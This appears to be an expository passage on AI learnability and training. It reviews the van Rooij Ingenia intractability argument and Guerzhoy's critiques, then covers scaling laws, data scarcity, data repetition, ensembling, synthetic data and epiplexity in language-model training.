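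Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that some AI companies are wrong to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, as inevitable and close. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that looks like a mind without approximating one. They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building the abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole. If a current system seems human-like, they conclude that people have not tested it critically enough, and they cite cases where more rigorous tests revealed differences from humans.

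### One symbol for two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D stands for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, it is the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The appendix to the original paper assumes that M learns "regardless of the distribution". A method that learns human behavior might fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the four-step procedure would not work. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, also published this reply in 2026.

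Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to image classification. If the situations are the photographs in ImageNet and the behaviors are their labels, every step stays the same, because the proof assumes only one thing about D, that a computer can sample it quickly. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify these photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012.

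Guerzhoy considers it a remote possibility that the networks succeeded at an intractable task, and adds an example of a task that is certainly easy. The learner has to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. It can compute the average brightness of each training image and choose a cutoff that fits the labels. As with the thresholds on the number line, 106 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

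The argument fails when M is this brightness learner. Suppose a Perfect-vs-Chance distribution has a perfect program, but its labels have nothing to do with brightness. The learner finds no useful cutoff, so the procedure wrongly answers that no perfect program exists. The brightness learner therefore doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and its existence doesn't contradict any theorem. The same could be true of a method that learns human behavior.

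Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem is NP-complete. A fast algorithm can solve the puzzle if each condition involves at most two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealized conditions make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. But requiring a method to work on every distribution makes the task harder, and Guerzhoy points out that they haven't shown Ingenia's task is still easier overall. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behavior is learnable.

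### The limit on general-purpose learners

Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if M must succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. It is then a theorem about general-purpose learners, and its conclusion is close to what Valiant argued in 1984. Blanc and colleagues note that the definition of a pseudorandom function already implies that no polynomial-time learner can learn it.

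Beating chance slightly on every distribution is also a much greater ability than it sounds. In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that such a learner can be turned into one of any desired accuracy, by running it on successively harder mixtures of the examples and combining the resulting rules. (The combined rule may be longer than a limit such as K allows.)

The Ingenia theorem assumes only that RP differs from NP, which is weaker than the cryptographic assumptions, but it depends heavily on the size limit K. Hirahara's construction divides a secret bit into shares so that only certain groups of shares can reconstruct it, then encrypts each share with a separate random key. The input contains all the encrypted shares, and the label is the secret bit. A program that stores the keys for one of these groups can decrypt the group's shares and compute the label. The shortest such program is about as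 long as the keys for the smallest group that can reconstruct the bit, and even estimating the size of that group is NP-hard.

For example, suppose 100 managers each have a 10,000-bit key. A program that stores all the keys is about a million bits long and always gives the correct label. If some group of ten managers can reconstruct the secret, a program of about 100,000 bits is enough. If every group that can reconstruct it is much larger, no program of 100,000 bits does noticeably better than guessing.

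Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data. By the finite-class formula, such a rule will also predict well if there are enough examples. A fast learner could therefore learn all these distributions if it were allowed a longer program. Finding out whether a short program exists is the hard part. The NP-hardness of learning three-term DNF formulas similarly disappeared when the learner could output a different kind of formula.

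Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia have more memory, which raises K. The theorem then implies that some distributions are hard under the new limit, but these may differ from the ones that were hard before. Showing that some distributions stay hard however much memory a fast learner uses requires something like the cryptographic proofs.

The theorem also concerns computing time, not a shortage of data. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the number of examples needed to identify a good program of K bits is proportional to K. For a program of a trillion bits, the finite-class formula gives about 14 trillion examples for an error of at most 5 percent. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take astronomical amounts of time and samples. But the theorem only rules out a running time polynomial in n and gives no figure for situations of any particular length.

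### The later statements

*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) repeats that learning human-level cognition is intractable, and says that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. It also makes the claim's scope clearer, saying that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks but, by the Ingenia theorem, cannot predict human performance across all domains. The preprint had said that AI systems cannot possibly approximate human behavior in any reliable way. The published article says that they cannot realistically do so in a reliable, domain-general way.

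This distinction suggests an answer to the ImageNet example. Labeling photographs is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers, whereas a person can play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel. If the difficulty is getting a single system to handle an unlimited range of situations, success on any number of separate tasks is weak evidence that AI can overcome it.

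Generality may well make human behavior hard to learn, but the proof never uses it. The definition of AI-by-Learning does not distinguish a distribution that covers many domains from one that covers a single domain. An unlimited number of possible situations does not by itself make a task hard, because the brightness rule works for images of any size. To turn this answer into a proof, someone would have to define generality mathematically and derive the hardness from it.

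Van Rooij's September 2026 essay *Computational complexity for hype immunity* sets out the concepts behind this view. An algorithm is a finite procedure that works when followed mindlessly, so a system that relies on people to fill gaps in its steps doesn't qualify. Van Rooij argues that if thinking is computation, the functions the mind computes must be tractable, meaning that some algorithm computes them with a reasonable amount of time and other resources.

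The speed of human thinking does not refute the Ingenia theorem, because a program can run quickly and still be very hard to find, like one that decrypts a cipher using a secret key. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that a fast program for human-like behavior exists but that machine learning can't find it in a feasible time.

The essay also describes a more lenient standard, fixed-parameter tractability. An algorithm meets it if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input and steeply only with some parameter k that is usually small. The previous section's method for learning a rule by asking questions meets this standard, because its running time is polynomial in n and 2^k, where k is the number of relevant bits. When k is 10, 2^k is only 1,024, however many bits the input has.

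Van Rooij presents this standard as a way to judge theories of the mind, but it also applies to learning. A problem that is NP-hard in general may become tractable when the right parameter is small. A proof that human behavior is hard to learn would therefore have to show that no feature of human behavior makes learning it tractable in this way.

### What a proof about human behavior would need

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that a proof about human behavior needs a mathematical description of that behavior, which is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the scenes people respond to have regularities that random images lack. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the proof to distributions that a computer can sample quickly, but these still include distributions full of gibberish that no person would produce, so the restriction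 captures very little of that structure.

The existing definition of success would also need to change. It only requires a program to beat chance, which makes the theorem more impressive for arbitrary distributions but is too low a bar to define human-like AI. Suppose the behaviors are typed replies. A person might type "I don't know" in most situations, while nearly all random strings of characters are gibberish. A program that always replies "I don't know" would then beat chance by a wide margin, so the formal AI-by-Learning problem would have a trivial solution for human behavior.

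Another way to repair the proof might be to find some part of human behavior that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ciphers, so perhaps their behavior contains examples of nearly every hard function. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data include their notes, learning may become much easier, as it did for parities with worked steps. The data may even contain Python code for the same algorithm.

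A task can be impossible to learn for the uninteresting reason that the data leave out crucial information. For example, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret list of random bits used only once, without seeing the pad. Guerzhoy therefore asks for an argument that the hard part of the task matters in its own right. Even then, the hard part might be small. If 1 percent of human behavior consisted of unpredictable encryption, a program could still learn the other 99 percent.

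The third obstacle is inductive bias. No learner does well on every problem (the no-free-lunch theorem), but some learner may be well suited to human behavior, just as convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, are well suited to photographs. A repaired proof would have to rule out every helpful bias. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a good one, but no one has proved that finding one is impossible.

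Van Rooij and colleagues make assumptions that guarantee a suitable method exists if it only has to work for human behavior. They assume that some program generates this behavior, and they allow that the program may be fast. If it fits on Ingenia's computer, one possible "learning method" ignores the data and outputs that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but because it exists, no theorem can rule out every fast method for this one distribution. A proof that limits real engineers would have to address how hard it is for people to find a suitable method with the knowledge they have, which is a different problem from AI-by-Learning.

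### Other arguments about what AI can learn

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the same author sorted arguments against human-level language models into five groups, according to the obstacle they claim:

| Claimed obstacle | What the argument asserts about human-level language |
|---|---|
| Computability | No computer program can produce it |
| Complexity | Producing it takes too much computation |
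| Learnability | Models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data |
| Representation | No setting of a model's weights can produce it |
| Category error | It isn't a computational process at all |

Guerzhoy found that many arguments about human-level AI are claims about learnability, even when they seem to be about something else. For example, Yann LeCun has argued that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of the world, and Judea Pearl has argued that it needs the ability to reason about the effects of interventions. Large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, probably including these, so Guerzhoy reads both arguments as claims that training on text won't produce them. He also counts the argument by van Rooij and colleagues as a claim about learnability.

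Training a better model can disprove a claim that something cannot be learned. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and that probably no model trained only on text could. According to Guerzhoy, the success of GPT-3, published the same year, refuted this prediction.

The size of the learnability group depends partly on how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. He treats a claim that language models lack a certain mechanism as a claim about learning unless there is a reason not to. Roger Penrose's argument, however, is about computability. It relies on Gödel's theorems, which show that some mathematical truths have no proof in a given formal system. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorem that single-layer networks can't compute certain functions is about representation.

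Guerzhoy also questions whether arguments of this kind should assume that P differs from NP. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P equals NP, he argues, then either P equals NP or something extraordinarily improbable happened on Earth. But his own comparison with logic puzzles suggests a third possibility, that P differs from NP and the particular problem evolution solved is one of the easy cases.

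## Whether data or computing power limits training in practice

Whether a developer should increase the data or the computing power used to train a network depends on how much of each they already have. Worst-case theorems therefore can't settle the question.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a learner's excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible rule, into three parts:

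excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Approximation error arises when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the best possible rule. Estimation error arises because the rule that fits a limited sample best may not be the best one in the class. Optimization error arises when the learner stops before it has found the best-fitting rule.

Suppose the best possible rule in the clinic misclassifies 8 percent of patients and the best conjunction misclassifies 12 percent. The conjunction that best fits the training sample misclassifies 15 percent of patients, and a program that stops early returns one that misclassifies 16 percent. Its excess error of 8 points consists of 4 points of approximation error, 3 of estimation error and 1 of optimization error.

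If the clinic has only 500 records and plenty of computing time, the program can reduce the optimization error to almost nothing. After that, the clinic needs more records, not faster computers, to improve the results. Bottou and Bousquet call this a small-scale problem. In a large-scale problem, there are more examples than the computer can process in the time allowed, so collecting more doesn't help. Less precise optimization can then lower the total error, because it leaves time to process more examples.

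This helps explain why people train networks on small batches. With a million examples, one step of gradient descent on the whole data set takes as much computation as a million steps on single examples. Single-example steps are worse at minimizing error on the training data, but they still reduce error on new examples faster. Bottou and Bousquet derived upper bounds on the training time for models that are linear in their weights. In the least favorable case they consider, halving the excess error takes slightly more than four times as long with whole-data steps, but only twice as long with single-example steps.

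### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers estimate the effects of size and data by training many small models and fitting a formula to their losses. The usual formula, called a scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the terms. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, A/N^α is the cost of a model that is too small, and B/D^β is the cost of too little data.

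The model term corresponds to approximation error. The data term combines estimation and optimization error, because a model trained on each token once also takes fewer training steps when there are fewer tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a computing budget fixes the product of N and D, and the law can be used to find the best balance between them.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known fit in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla. Their exponent for parameters was 0.34, and they recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. Later fits differ. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on a newer collection of text and obtained

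L = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435.

This formula gives a best ratio of about 105 tokens per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters and about 60 for one with 500 million, so the rule of 20 does not hold for all model sizes.

The same formula shows how the tighter limit changes. For a model with 100 million parameters, doubling either the data or the parameters doubles the amount of computing.

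| Training tokens | Loss | Loss with twice the data | Loss with twice the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.48 | 3.96 | 4.29 |
| 15 billion | 3.09 | 2.93 | 2.89 |

With a billion tokens, more data helps much more than a larger model. The two are equally useful at about 9 billion tokens, and at 15 billion a larger model helps slightly more.

### Why a fitted curve is not a theorem

If the formula held exactly, E would be the average unpredictability of the text, the counterpart of the Bayes error for yes/no questions. A loss of 1.35 corresponds to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. But E is an extrapolation, because the smallest loss the formula gives for one pass within the tested range is about 2.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6. E also depends on the text, how it is divided into tokens, and how much of the preceding text the model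 reads.

A PAC lower bound covers every possible learner, but a scaling law is fitted to results from particular training methods and can fail when the method changes. Lovelace and colleagues fitted a scaling law for repeated data. For 100 million tokens, it implies that the best achievable loss falls until training uses about 10^18 operations, then rises. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, traced this apparent limit to training settings that suited small models and short runs. With better settings and several models instead of one, the loss kept falling up to 10^20 operations, the most they tried.

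### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest several times. They estimated an 80 percent chance that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

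The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers use their computing power. Many train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal under the scaling law, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Using five times the optimal amount of data would exhaust the stock by 2027, according to the forecast. Using the optimal amount would leave enough text for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028.

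The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. These findings meant that developers could use more of the existing text, though the total amount had not grown much in two years.

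Growth rates suggest that data will become the tighter limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the computing used to train language models quadruples each year. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, quadrupling the computing doubles the number of tokens needed. Developers can instead enlarge the model and keep the data fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing balanced between model size and data, before the gains level off.

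The shortage is already more serious for some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, and Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Beijing plans to build national AI data sets by 2028. Developers are also looking for text outside the web. Booksellers' sales rose about fivefold within months as AI companies ordered old books in lots of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article by a Chinese technology site. These purchases show that AI companies will pay for human writing, but they don't show that the companies have used up the text on the web.

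### Reading the same text again

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same data for up to about four epochs, or full passes, worked almost as well as training on fresh data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, in the same study, gains remained worthwhile up to roughly 16 epochs and ended at about 40.

Their formula assumes that each repetition is worth less than the one before but never does harm. Later experiments contradict this. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss starts to rise after too many repetitions, both in general training and in later training on a special subject. Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

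P × R × N/U,

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra epochs and P comes from the fit. A larger model overfits repeated text more, so it should read the text fewer times.

They tested this advice with 500 million tokens and a computing budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. Under the ordinary Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated tokens as new, the best choice was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs. Under the new formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about 17.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 20.4 for the smaller model.

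Qin and colleagues measure how much fresh text a repeated text can replace. They find that the value of all the repetitions together approaches a limit, R*, counted in extra copies of the data. After r extra epochs, the data are worth

1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

copies. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R* of about 8.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 2.1 for one with 3 billion. Four epochs are then worth about 3.5 copies to the smaller model and 2.6 to the larger. The second figure extrapolates beyond the models they trained, but it agrees with the trend that Lovelace and colleagues found.

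Training text can be rewritten instead of repeated. Qin and colleagues had a language model rephrase each document as questions and answers, tables and other formats. This helped small models with little data more than repetition did. Their fit suggests that rephrasing would not help models with at least 7 billion parameters. However, all the paraphrases came from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a better model might produce more useful ones.

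How much repetition helps also depends on the stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that had already been trained on a large body of text and were then trained further on long worked solutions. For the same amount of computing, training many times on a small set could work better than training fewer times on a larger one.

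### Little data and ample computing

Several groups have simulated a future shortage of training text by giving models very little text and as much computing power as they could use. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that, with standard methods, both extra epochs and extra parameters eventually raised the loss. Penalizing large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual let larger models keep improving. Ensembling, which means training several models independently and averaging their predictions, helped further.

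| Method | Loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best result | 3.75 |
| Stronger penalty, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited number | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, unlimited size and number | 3.17 |

The last three figures are limits extrapolated from fitted curves. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the lowest of them. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Much of the benefit doesn't require a huge final model. When they trained a single model on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

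Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the computing power needed to train ensembles. They saved a copy of a model at regular intervals during training and raised the learning rate after each one so that the next copy would be different. They also trained later copies to match the predictions of earlier ones. With 100 million tokens and 960 epochs in total, the combined models did as well as a baseline trained on about 12.9 times as much data. This baseline differs from the one used by Kim and colleagues, so the two factors aren't comparable. Random masking, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave a smaller gain, equivalent to about 1.3 times as much data.

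Baron and colleagues worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size, epochs and the number of models. With 100 million tokens, the earlier approach reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations. Their method reached 3.27 with the same budget and below 3.20 with ten times as much. Beyond a certain budget, their formula assigns nearly all additional computing to more models, since larger models and further epochs mainly lead to overfitting.

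These studies show that computing can replace some data, but only in very large amounts. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 100 million tokens would take 3 × 10^15 operations. Baron and colleagues used up to about 33,000 times that. Nobody has tested these methods at such a ratio on trillions of tokens. If the 5.17-fold gain carried over, it would offset a little over two years of growth in the need for data, assuming that need doubles every year.

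### Data that computing can produce

Developers can also use computing power to produce new training data. One approach trains a model on artificial non-language sequences, such as patterns from simple grid simulations, before training it on ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that this saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training for a model with 3 billion parameters. The benefit came from tasks that taught the model to retrieve information from far back in a sequence, not from any resemblance to grammar. The benefit shrank when the later training data contained no web text.

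Training on artificial data also takes computing time that could go to training on real text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) therefore separates whether the extra phase helps at all from whether it is worth the computing time when the total is fixed. When the phase had its own computing budget, it could help models that had little real text.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become the training data. The game-playing program AlphaZero used no human games. It reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. Computing power limits such training, provided that a program can judge the results reliably. A program can often do this in mathematics and programming, but it can't check in the same way whether an essay is wise. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that mathematics and programming were the fields in which synthetic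 data had reliably helped.

### Does code improve faster because its feedback is richer?

In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) argues that the information a task gives the learner limits progress more than model size does. Code has strict rules, a compiler can often locate a mistake, and a function that works in one program usually works in another. In supervised training, a program of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 correct answers, one for each token the model must predict. In reinforcement learning, the same program may provide only one result, pass or fail.

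Zhao ranks tasks on five levels, from those where no observation can distinguish the possible answers to those where a program can check every output immediately. Image classification is in the middle because its labels are noisy. Compiling a program and checking a formal proof are at the top, where Zhao expects larger models and more data to bring predictable improvement.

Parities support the general principle, since feedback on intermediate steps, such as running totals, can turn a hopeless search into an easy one without changing the rule. But the number of correct answers per token can't explain why models have improved faster at code than at prose, because supervised training on a novel also supplies the correct next token every time. The difference must come from something else, such as the regularity of code or the fact that it can be run.

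AlphaZero is evidence against the claim that a single verdict teaches too little. The result of a game of Go is also one bit, and it doesn't show which of the hundred or more moves was a mistake. But the program could play as many games as its computers allowed. A reliable verdict that is easy to obtain can therefore make up for its lack of detail, if the learner succeeds often enough to get started.

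Zhao's reply to the success of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning is that they start with supervised training and then rely on compilers, tests or checks of individual steps. This fits the importance of a good checker, but Zhao is also conceding that sparse feedback can be very effective once a model has learned from text. Zhao is wrong that language models "cannot prove mathematical theorems". AI models found the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a computer checked the proofs. Zhao's own ranking puts proof checking at the top and would have led to a better forecast.

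The paper does not vary feedback while holding data and computing power constant in any experiment. Code also differs from other subjects in how much of it is available and how much companies invest in it, so comparing fields can't show how much of the progress is due to feedback.

### Children and language models

The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on the amount of text a child might encounter, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the recommended 20. That is about 14 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

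Children also see, touch and act. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as about 30 tokens. At that rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would see about 6 billion tokens' worth in 13 years. The model's text is still more than 2,000 times as large. This comparison is rough because the conversion reflects how AI systems encode video, not how much the eye takes in. A child can also ask questions and test guesses, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network usually starts with random weights.

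The experiments on scarce data used about as much text as a child hears. The models that Mandal and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens correctly answered 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Models trained on trillions of tokens can do much better. People learn a language from far fewer words, so the number of tokens that current models read reflects current training methods and is not a minimum for every learner. The comparison doesn't show whether a network could learn as efficiently as people from text alone.

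### Which limit is tighter?

Lovelace and colleagues argue that "data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They point out that developers now filter text heavily and train on the best of it repeatedly. The case is strongest for specialized subjects and for languages with little written text, where developers can easily afford more computing power than they can use on the available data.

Evidence also suggests that computing power has limited general-purpose models more than data has. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers had met no major obstacle to growth except the supply of chips, and that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb also supports this view. It estimates the amount of computation above which training a second model is better than using it all on one, a sign that data have become scarce. For 14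 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 1.3 × 10^29 operations, more than 20,000 times what it took to train Llama 3-70B. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the estimate could be far off, but the margin is large.

Qin and colleagues distinguish between training runs limited by computing power, by data and by model size. A run can move from one group to another as its budget grows, as happened in the example with 100 million parameters.

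Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a reason why data and computing can't be fully separated. How much a learner can get out of a data set depends on how much computing it can use. To measure this, they look for the program that gives the shortest description of the data X, among all programs that run within a time limit T. The length of the description is

(length of the program P) + (average of log₂(1/P(X))),

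where P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The program contains the regularities, and the remaining term counts the bits needed to specify everything it can't predict. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity.

Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all sequences as equally likely describes them as well as any other program. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure cipher also has almost none for observers restricted to polynomial time. If the cipher expands a random 128-bit key into a million bits, the output looks to these observers like nearly a million bits of noise, while an observer with unlimited time would find only 128 bits of uncertainty.

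Computing can also create something to learn. In the Game of Life, a simple rule determines how black and white squares on a grid change at each step. An observer with enough time can apply the rule, but one with less time may predict better by learning about the shapes that form and move across the grid, which takes a longer program than the rule. AlphaZero's network is similarly much larger than a description of the game and the training method. Computing may also explain a surprising result from Kim and colleagues, who trained a model on real text mixed with the output of another model of the same size. The second model did better than the first. The artificial text contained no new facts about the world, but producing it took computing that the second model could benefit from.

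Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by adding up how far the loss is above its final value during training. If the loss averages half a bit above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes. Zhao cites measurements of this kind in which more than 99 percent of the information in images was unpredictable detail, while text contained proportionally more structure. A token of text can therefore be much more useful to a learner than a token of image data, a difference that token counts don't measure.

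The definition makes precise how epiplexity depends on computing, but more computing doesn't always extract more structure. With unlimited time, the learner in the Game of Life needs only the short rule, and the epiplexity falls. Finzi and colleagues' general existence theorem guarantees only a small amount of structure, which grows with the logarithm of the data's size. High epiplexity also doesn't mean that the structure is useful for a particular task. A developer choosing between more text and more chips still has to train small models and compare the results.
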